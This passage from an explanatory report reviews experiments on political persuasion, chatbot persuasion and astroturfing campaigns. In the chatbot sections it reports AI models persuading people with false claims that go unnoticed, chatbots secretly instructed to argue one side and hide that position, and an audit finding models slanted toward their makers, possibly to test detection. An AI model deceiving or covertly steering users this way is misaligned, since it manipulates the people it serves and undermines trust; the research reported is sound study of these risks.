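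In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people over 29 weeks in 2016. Each week they showed a national sample either current presidential campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. More than 90 percent of those who saw a political advertisement said so afterwards, but the average one shifted opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a study of this size.

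Coppock and colleagues found little sign that this small average effect hid large effects on particular people or a few very effective advertisements. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than loyal party supporters. In a field trial, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran online advertisements that were shown more than 1.1 million times. They compared vote shares by precinct and again found a small effect.

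These results suggest that a large advertising budget alone cannot win an election. But opinions of presidential candidates are among the hardest to change, and a company seeking support for a new technology usually faces opinions that are less fixed.

### When campaigns do better

Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in ballot measures, where voters decide a question directly and see no party labels beside the answers. Contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Their average for party primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, and Coppock and colleagues found no sign that advertisements worked better in the primaries than in the general election. The evidence for larger effects is therefore firmer for ballot measures than for primaries.

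A vote on driverless taxis would be more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. The same is probably true of many questions about AI, as long as the parties have not taken clearly opposite sides. Someone who has never thought about licensing AI systems has no party position to follow and knows few arguments, so the first leaflet she reads has less to compete with.

Campaigns have also had some success in general elections by finding voters who disagree with a candidate on something important and don't yet know it. One campaign surveyed voters to find those who might be open to persuasion, then wrote to them. The letters moved votes by 3.9 points, but the method reaches few people because most voters don't answer such surveys. Kalla and Broockman think the approach works only when a candidate has taken an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily on finding the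 right voters.

The letters worked, apparently because they told people an unwelcome fact they did not know. If telling the right voters such a fact can lower a candidate's support by several points, a company may keep several points of support by not disclosing an unwelcome test result. This applies at least to support among people who care about the result, such as the cyclist in the taxi dispute.

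### Messages about AI

On this account, public opinion on AI should be open to persuasion, since many people have heard of AI but have not decided how governments should regulate it. Two recent experiments suggest this is partly true.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read a short text about how AI can save energy, attributed to a scientist for one group and a journalist for the other. Two more read about AI's own energy use and emissions, with the same two attributions, and a control group read nothing. All five groups then answered questions, most of them on a scale from −100 to 100.

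| Outcome | Control group | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | not given here | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The texts greatly changed participants' beliefs about the facts but barely changed their views on regulation. The positive text's effect on those views was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The negative text's effect was significant but only 5.4 points, less than 3 percent of the 200-point scale. Even after reading the positive text about AI and energy, the average participant still clearly favoured stricter regulation.

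Subsidies seem to be an exception, since the positive text raised support for them by 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the text was about making buildings more efficient and the subsidy was for equipment that does this. Readers had just learned of a benefit when they were asked whether to pay for it. A campaign that chooses both the information and the question can do the same. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

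People who read a short one-sided text, of either kind, rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that people had not previously considered AI's energy use and its energy savings together.

Critics often complain that companies and journalists mislead the public about what AI can do by describing it as if it were a person, for instance by writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this complaint in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about chatbots' underlying models and about recommendation systems, and made two versions of each. In one version, for example, large models "behave in ways" that mathematical theories rule out, while in the other they "exhibit patterns" that challenge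 those theories. The participants read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test. Before and after reading, they answered questions about jobs, safety testing, responsibility for harm and loss of human control.

The wording made no substantial difference. With the data for both technologies combined, the results favoured "little or no effect" on every outcome except one, which was inconclusive. The experiment had 815 usable participants, so it could have missed a small effect, and it did not test the effect of reading such language every day for years.

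To check that a text could change anyone's views in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another packet to 97 of these participants. It contained articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming: by the team's calculation, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had really shifted than if they had not. For the second, the figure was 37. (These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure how strong the evidence for a change is, and not how big the change was.)

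There was evidence, though, that frightening articles had little or no effect on how far people held developers responsible for harm, or on their expectations about AI replacing workers. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which one would expect such articles to affect most.

The danger packet is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. Hou and colleagues compared these 97 readers with their own earlier answers, not with a control group, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also answered right after reading, and their change of opinion may not last a month, since early campaign effects faded in American elections.

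The two experiments suggest that the content of a text about AI matters more than its vocabulary. They also show that a company can raise support for a subsidy by describing the benefits, and that its critics can lower confidence in safety testing by describing the dangers. Neither side is manufacturing opinion if its claims are accurate and the other side can answer.

### Hearing both frames

Political scientists call a change in stated opinion a *framing effect* when it comes from stressing one aspect of an issue rather than another. For example, residents would probably be more in favour of driverless taxis after a conversation about drunk drivers than after one about taxi drivers losing their jobs. Early framing experiments usually gave each person only one frame, although in ordinary life people often hear the other side's reply. The large effects in these experiments led many scholars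 to conclude that elites could manipulate the public almost at will.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that politics hardly ever works like that, because each side promotes its own frame and citizens hear both. In their experiments, people who got only one frame tended to follow it, while people who got both tended to choose the side that fitted their existing values. A resident who hears about both the drunk drivers and the lost jobs can still favour the taxis if they care most about road safety, or oppose them if they care most about employment. Kalla and Broockman, summarising later work by James Druckman, write that hearing both sides limits framing effects and often eliminates them.

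Dennis Chong and Druckman added that the effect of competition between frames depends on how strong each frame is. People who hear a strong argument and a weak one end up closer to the strong one, and repeating the weak one does little to change that. This is fairly reassuring, although a "strong" frame is one that people find convincing, which may have little to do with the facts.

The taxi drivers also cannot frame a test result that only the company has. Kalla and Broockman cite work by Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus in which new information about the substance of a choice changed people's attitudes, but stressing one consideration or another did little once people had that information. This suggests that the most valuable thing a campaign can control is what information people get.

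### Estimating what a campaign could do

These findings allow a rough estimate of how far a campaign might move public opinion. The estimate is the effect on each person reached, times the share of the public reached, times the share of the effect that lasts until it matters, minus the same product for the opponents' campaign.

Suppose the taxi company wants to win a city referendum on an unfamiliar question. Its advertising shifts support by 3 points among the people it reaches, near the average Kalla and Broockman found for ballot measures. If it reaches 60 percent of voters and half of the effect lasts until the vote, the company gains 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 points. The taxi drivers' advertising is just as persuasive and fades at the same rate, but it reaches only 30 percent of voters, so it reduces the company's gain by 0.45 points, to 0.45.

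The next table compares this case with an easier and a harder one. The inputs are guesses based on the experiments. Assuming that half the effect lasts probably overstates the campaigner's success, given how quickly early effects disappeared in general elections.

| Situation | Effect on people reached | Share reached | Share lasting | Taken back by opponents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
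| Familiar contest, equal opponents | 0.7 points | 80% | 25% | 0.14 points | 0 |
| Unfamiliar issue, weaker opponents | 3 points | 60% | 50% | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| Unfamiliar issue, no opponents | 5 points | 80% | 50% | 0 | 2 points |

A gain of 0.45 points among 400,000 voters means that 1,800 people switch sides. This changes the margin by 3,600 votes, which would decide a close referendum. In the last case, the company could turn a 49 percent defeat into a 51 percent victory.

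To raise support from 35 to 51 percent with the same reach and persistence as in the last row, advertising would have to move the people it reached by 40 points. No large, precise experiment in this literature has found an effect close to that size. Critics who allege that a company's advertising alone turned widespread hostility into majority support therefore need unusually good evidence, as does a company that says a few well-funded campaigners turned a contented public against it. It is much more plausible that money tipped an even contest or swayed people who had no opinion.

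The first number is the weakest part of the calculation because it is based on treating a whole campaign as a single exposure, while a real company may advertise for years. The totals would be many times larger if every repetition added as much as the first exposure, but they would hardly change if people stopped noticing after the third.

### What short experiments leave out

An experiment needs a group that has not had the treatment, and for the most powerful influences there may be no such group. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a presidential race, voters have already taken in whatever they care to remember from the news. One more leaflet then has no effect, but the months of coverage before it may still have had one. If everyone in a country has been hearing for ten years that a technology is inevitable, the treatment and control groups have both heard it, so comparing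 them will show no effect from it. The political scientist Larry Bartels wrote in *Messages received* (1993) that the persuasive effects of the mass media may be "more fugitive than minimal".

Studies of news coverage over time point in the same direction. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared changes in Americans' policy preferences between surveys with what network television news had reported in the meantime. News content accounted for a high proportion of the changes. News commentators and experts strongly moved opinion toward their positions, while special interest groups tended to push it away from theirs. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because commentators may sometimes have been following opinion or reacting to the same events as everyone else. But if the findings are even roughly right, a company does better when an expert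 makes its case than when it speaks for itself, which gives it a motive to hide its part in the message.

Experiments are also little help in studying how issues are kept off the public agenda. U.S. Steel's reputation kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary, and there was no advertisement that a researcher could have randomly assigned people to see.

Experiments on voters also do not measure what politicians expect voters to think. Zaller uses the political scientist V. O. Key's term "latent opinion" for views that may not show up in polls today but could decide the next election. In 1963, President Kennedy privately told a journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the communists and still be re-elected. Polls at the time did not show that the public was so committed to Vietnam. Kennedy acted on his guess anyway, and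 Zaller thinks he may have been right. A campaign aimed at officials could try to influence guesses like his.

The last gap matters most for induced support, which often depends on a fact that people never learned. To detect it, researchers could tell a random half of the company's supporters the missing fact and see how many changed their minds. Brodeur and colleagues came close to this with their negative text, although AI's energy use is publicly known. Telling people about it changed their beliefs about AI and the environment by 29 points but raised their support for regulation by only 5, so not knowing about it can explain only a small part of people's views on regulating AI companies. To run this experiment for the taxis, someone would first have to obtain the results of the tests at dusk. Until then, every group in every experiment is missing the same fact, so researchers cannot learn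 how much it matters by comparing the groups.

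## Experiments and audits with chatbots

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections at any length and very little cost, so the small effects of advertising and canvassing may be a poor guide to what conversational AI can do. In Zaller's terms, a conversation could greatly raise the chance that someone accepts a message, but it has less effect on whether they receive it, because people have to start the conversation and keep it going. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Most other experiments have paid people to have the conversation, and so measure only whether they accept the message.

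Chatbots are good at getting people to accept a message. The psychology news site PsyPost reported an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

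### Out-arguing the experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, a harder test than comparing it with advertisements. Participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI models tried to supply as much information as possible, the strategy the group's 2025 research had found most effective.

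| Persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points |
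| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same people | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six models from four companies | about 13 points |

The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by about 4 points. None of the 275 individuals in the debating and online groups did better than the AI average.

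In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only matched the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

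But the claims were not reliably true. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. The false claims were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Still, it suggests that a chatbot could win support by deception in a conversation that is plainly an argument, and that the people it deceived would rarely notice.

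Most of the effect had worn off when the team resurveyed 2,782 people in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The AI's remaining effect, from one short chat, was still larger than that of the early campaign contacts in American elections. However, the participants had signed up for paid surveys, and few people will spend 15 minutes of their own time arguing with a stranger about policy.

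### Telling people that it is a machine

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI's success probably didn't depend on this, so a rule requiring labels may do little to contain it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. Disclosing AI authorship may even help persuasion in some cases. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to the other side's arguments when they thought an AI had supplied them.

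People nevertheless disapprove. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. The participants then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk to them. The descriptions differed in whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

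On seven-point scales, people in both countries rated the outreach more than half a point less acceptable when it used a chatbot, and their opinion of the organisation behind it fell by about as much. They also reacted worse to an open intention to persuade, mainly because they felt it threatened their freedom to think for themselves. Yet they were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was a chatbot. They were reacting to a description of a campaign they disagreed with, and might have responded better to a real conversation, or to one with an ally.

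A campaign that hides its use of AI therefore protects its reputation but probably gains little persuasive power. Labels are also a limited remedy for hidden influence, because "AI-generated" identifies the tool but not the sponsor.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a company could give its chatbot subtler instructions. Many people assume that hidden influence is the most powerful kind, because nobody resists an argument they haven't noticed.

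Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effects of such instructions. (Kalla also co-wrote the review of canvassing experiments.) They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

The first group used a chatbot that had a confidential instruction to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction limited these arguments to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs or money. The second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. The third group did too, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued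 against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on an index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words on the subject, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

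(A standard deviation is a measure of how widely opinions vary, which lets researchers compare effects on different scales.)

The hidden campaign mostly failed at Zaller's first step. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. The campaign also did poorly at the second step. Its estimated effect on people the argument reached was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but their opinions moved no further.

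On average, the hidden-argument group rated its chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary-chatbot group did, and was slightly less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company seeking a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make it easier to catch.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can reshape people's politics through asides. It also means that the size of a change in opinion is a poor guide to whether anyone manufactured it. The 1-point shift came from the kind of hidden influence that counts as manufacturing support, while the 21-point shift came from open persuasion, which doesn't count if the claims are true.

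Hidden influence could still matter, partly because of its reach. The open conversation shifted the index about ten times as much as the hidden campaign, so a company that ran the hidden instruction on all its users would achieve about as much as one that got a tenth of them to sit through an open argument, which might be hard to arrange. The open conversation's effect may also have faded. The researchers measured it immediately and cancelled a later survey, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect in the British study, about 3 points would remain after some months.

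In a more worrying pilot study on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, the chatbot had confidential instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to mention no harms unless asked, and never to reveal that it had an assigned position. The others got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden asides. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was undetectable after nine. The fivefold ratio is rough because the team had not registered this analysis in advance and the two studies differ in subject and comparison group.

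The pilot induced support for a technology. It suggests that the asides failed because they were rare and brief, and that hiding the purpose of a conversation need not make it less persuasive. Giving a slanted answer to someone who has asked about the subject is more effective than inserting asides.

### What chatbots say about their makers

An AI company has a motive to slant its models' answers about itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for such a slant in 21 models from seven companies, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies, mainly from the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News. An AI model helped select the most damaging or controversial ones, and outside experts suggested others.

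They gave the models the stories using 25 prompt templates. In some they asked for a summary, and in others they asked whether the author was biased, whether to cancel a subscription, or whether the company needed more regulation. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

A simple average of these scores would be misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

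favourability = overall average + model + story + judge + template + θ × own + error

Here "own" is ½ when a model discusses its maker and −½ when it discusses another company, and θ is the model's partiality. As an invented example, suppose the average answer scores 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more favourable. Company A's model scores 0.05 above average when discussing other companies, and other companies' models score 0.10 below average when discussing A's scandals. Without partiality, A's model should score 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.45 on A's scandals. If it scores 0.60, its partiality is 0.15.

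| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is very strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. A value of 1 would mean that a chatbot completely favoured its maker and completely disfavoured everyone else, so no usable product would come near it. On the five-point scale, xAI's figure equals about 0.6 of a point, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's are each less than 0.2. No user could detect the smaller biases from a few conversations.

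The most obvious checks did not overturn the result. The judging models did not favour their own makers, and adjusting for stories too recent to be in a model's training data changed almost nothing. The newest models from the four companies tended to be the least partial, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. This could reflect a real reduction in bias, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Two Claude models sometimes disclosed, unprompted, that Anthropic had made them and advised users to allow for it, which no other model did.

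Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. It may have trained them to do so by accident, for instance by using its employees' writing as training data. Or a model may have developed the tendency on its own, because the company's good reputation serves the model's goals. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. The accidental one requires the fewest assumptions, but only the companies have the training records that could settle the matter. If a company trained or instructed its models this way deliberately, its public promises of neutrality were misleading.

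The measure is also comparative, so it shows that xAI's models are more favorable to xAI than the other scores would predict, but not which answers are accurate. Nor did the audit test whether the answers changed users' beliefs. The social-media pilot shows that slanted answers can change opinions, but its chatbot was instructed to argue one side, and most of the slants in the audit are far milder. To find out whether these milder slants create any support for AI companies, researchers would have to randomly assign users to receive biased or unbiased answers.

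### A comparison with deliberative polls

Chatbots might also leave people better informed. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed judging chatbots' influence against deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they hear balanced information and discuss it. They argue that if chatbots move opinion in the same direction as these polls do, there is some reason to think the influence is benign.

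Researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed some of 65 policy proposals taken from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners, not to persuade. Across the proposals, average shifts in opinion after the chats correlated with the shifts in the original polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the correlation seems to come from the content of the policy discussions. The six models had very similar effects.

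The original polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats left it about the same. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more inclined than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the comparison, because chatbots may change minds by a different route from deliberation even when the direction is the same. The polls are also an imperfect standard, since someone has to choose the briefing materials and the results go out of date, especially on AI. A chatbot that departs from them might even be giving better information. The researchers would be most concerned about departures that benefit the model's maker, but an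 overall correlation is a poor way to find these. If a chatbot matched the polls on 64 proposals and misled people about the one that affects its maker's profits, the correlation would hardly change.

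## Investigations of fake and secretly paid voices

If a campaign only needs officials to believe that the public supports it, it can invent supporters or pay people to voice support instead of persuading the public. Journalists, prosecutors and activists do most of the work of finding out whether a campaign has done this.

There are several ways to investigate the letter that the city council received in the retired teacher's name, and they prove different things. A suspicious clerk could compare its wording with other letters, check when they all arrived, or call the teacher. A reporter could look for payments, or for tracking codes if the campaign was online. A prosecutor could demand the contractor's emails.

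| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate text | The messages have a common source | Unions, churches and charities hand out form letters too, and real people sign them |
| Timing | Something set the messages off together | It may have been the news |
| Asking the named senders | Whether they agreed to send the message | People forget what they signed, and angry people are more likely to reply |
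| Payment records | Who paid whom, and for what | The payer may not have ordered any fraud, and the person who took the money may mean every word |
| Tracked links | Which firm measured the traffic from a post | The link doesn't show who hired the firm |
| Subpoenas | What the organisers knew and intended | A powerful party can use the same tool against genuine critics |

Form letters cause the most confusion. Identical letters from a thousand real people are evidence of support, though signing a letter shows less commitment than writing one. Subpoenas produce the best evidence, but the people who use them are not always neutral. The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* describes one that OpenAI served on a critic at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

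### The Microsoft letters

In 2001, while the US Justice Department and 18 states were deciding what penalty to seek from Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly, the states' attorneys general began to receive letters defending the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens’ Letters* (2001) traced the letters to two groups that Microsoft helped to fund.

One group, Citizens Against Government Waste, distributed letters that were identical except for the signature. Utah's attorney general received about 400 pro-Microsoft letters, and his office told the Deseret News that 350 of them had the same wording on the same stationery. Two had the typed names of dead people, and another gave the sender's city as "Tuscon, Utah", which does not exist.

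The two letters printed with dead people's names, which made the case famous, are weaker evidence of faked support than they sound. Relatives had crossed out the typed names and signed the letters themselves, so a living person was willing to sign each one. The names most likely came from an out-of-date mailing list.

The other group, Americans for Technology Leadership, was more careful. Its callers said they were conducting a poll about the case. Anyone who sided with Microsoft then received a letter to sign, with hand-stamped envelopes addressed to the state attorney general, the president and members of Congress. The letters differed in wording, typeface and colour. Iowa's attorney general received more than 50 in a month, no two alike, but four contained the sentence "Strong competition and innovation have been the twin hallmarks of the technology industry." The group's director first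 said that his staff had only suggested a few bullet points. When reporters asked why the phrases matched, he admitted that his staff had written the letters.

The duplicate text proved that the letters had a common author, but not that the opinions were fake. Most of the signers apparently existed, agreed with Microsoft and signed willingly, so their support was not fabricated. The campaign was still *astroturfing*, which means presenting a campaign that an interested party organised and paid for as a spontaneous citizens' movement. Some of the support is more doubtful, because three attorneys general said that residents had thought the state itself was asking for their views. When Minnesota's attorney general wrote back to the senders to explain his position, one replied, "I sure was misled."

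Microsoft said it was only answering years of lobbying by rivals such as Oracle and AOL. The rivals denied trying to stir up the public, but a month later Hopper (2001) reported for the Associated Press that a lobbyist for Microsoft's competitors had written the first draft of a letter of concern about Windows XP that six other attorneys general sent to the company. Opinions differ on how bad any of this is. Corliss (2002), in *Microsoft ghost-writing its support*, reported that Microsoft had itself drafted some of the comments that individuals filed on the case, and quoted a business ethicist who found this "a little tacky, but not unethical".

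### Eighteen million fake comments

The Microsoft campaign was expensive, since specialists in this work typically charged $25 to $75 per letter. By 2017, the price had collapsed.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal. In 2021, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them, about four in five, were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

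Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million of the fake comments sent to the FCC, or about 49 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the coalition hired six "lead generators", firms that collect the names of potential customers. They were supposed to attract real people with prizes such as gift cards and invite them to comment. Instead, nearly every one "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021).

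These comments are a clear case of fabricated support. Two US senators were among those who found comments in their own names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Checking with the named sender can prove that a particular comment is false, but it can't show who submitted it, and it gives a poor estimate of the total. Suppose investigators write to 1,000 named senders, 200 reply, and 160 of those say they never commented. The true share of fakes could be anywhere from 16 to 96 percent, because any number of the 800 who didn't reply could be real commenters. To find out who was responsible, the state's investigators had to obtain records from the companies involved.

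Those records also showed that the organisers wanted the comments to give "cover" to the FCC's chairman for a repeal that the industry had already sued to get. Forged comments serve that purpose as well as real ones until somebody checks them.

The New York attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though it said they had ignored red flags, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Critics often go further than these findings and say that the industry forged the comments. The industry ordered real comments, hid its part in collecting them, and didn't check closely what it received. Three of the lead generators paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, and the attorney general later secured another $615,000 from three more suppliers.

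About 9.3 million fake comments also opposed the repeal of net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of these, nearly as many as the whole industry campaign produced for the other side. The number of fake comments on one side is therefore a bad guide to how much money is behind it, and anyone who counted the comments for and against repeal would mostly have been counting fakes.

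Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three of the lead generators had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. The investigation linked similar fraud to another million fake comments submitted to regulators and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

### Copied posts about AI chips

The recent AI cases mostly involve social media, and no prosecutor has yet examined the records behind them. Much of the reporting comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the large AI companies. Its writers have more reason to look for fake support for the industry than for fake opposition to it, but they publish enough of their evidence for others to check their claims.

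In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published in Model Republic in January 2026, Tyler Johnston examined a burst of posts against the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would give Congress a say over exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. It had attracted little attention until 15 January, when conservative influencers on X began to attack it. Johnston quoted 13 posts from 12 accounts, all posted within about 27 hours.

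Some of the similarities are weak evidence of coordination. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", but so did many people in Washington. The timing is also ambiguous, because President Trump had approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China the day before, which would have got people talking about chips anyway. A better test would have counted the same phrases in posts by people known to have no connection with one another.

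The shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, because there are many ways to get something wrong and people who make the same odd error have probably been copying. Two of the accounts typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. If one post in 1,000 contains that slip by chance (an invented figure), the chance that at least two of 13 independent posts contain it is about 1 in 13,000. Several posts also blamed Democrats for the bill, although its author, Brian Mast, and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

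So at least some of the posts very probably drew on a common text, but that doesn't show that anyone paid for them. Johnston suspected Influenceable, which, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), recruits young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing the business relationship. Several of the 12 accounts had promoted films or causes linked to the company, and Johnston later learned that one of their owners had been a recruiter for it. But two of the accounts had labelled their earlier film promotions as paid partnerships, so their owners do take money for posts and sometimes disclose it. Johnston acknowledged that he didn't know whether Influenceable was involved, and that allies might have just shared talking points. He asked Nvidia, Influenceable and nine of the accounts for comment on a Friday night and published the next day, so their silence doesn't prove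 anything about whether the posts were paid for.

Mast was less cautious and accused Nvidia's chief executive of using "paid minions", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The case against Nvidia rests on motive, since the company opposed the bill and stood to lose billions. That motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the accusation, because people often benefit from things they didn't arrange.

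Johnston's later investigation in Model Republic, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026), concerned supporters who probably don't exist. He identified more than 400 accounts that had posted thousands of times since November 2025, generally on Nvidia's side. They posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80 percent of them as American, but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of these. Real people also disguise their location, so that alone would be weak evidence that the accounts were fake. But the same accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which is harder to explain if they belonged to real people. Someone was faking support for Nvidia, but nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for it. The company said that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried, without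 success, to find out who was behind them.

Duplicate text, such as a shared typo, is becoming less useful as a clue. In 2001, varying the wording of each letter took skilled labour, but a language model can now do it for almost nothing. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that used AI to write subtly different versions of the same political messages, making the posts harder to detect than copied ones.

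### Following the links to Urban Legend

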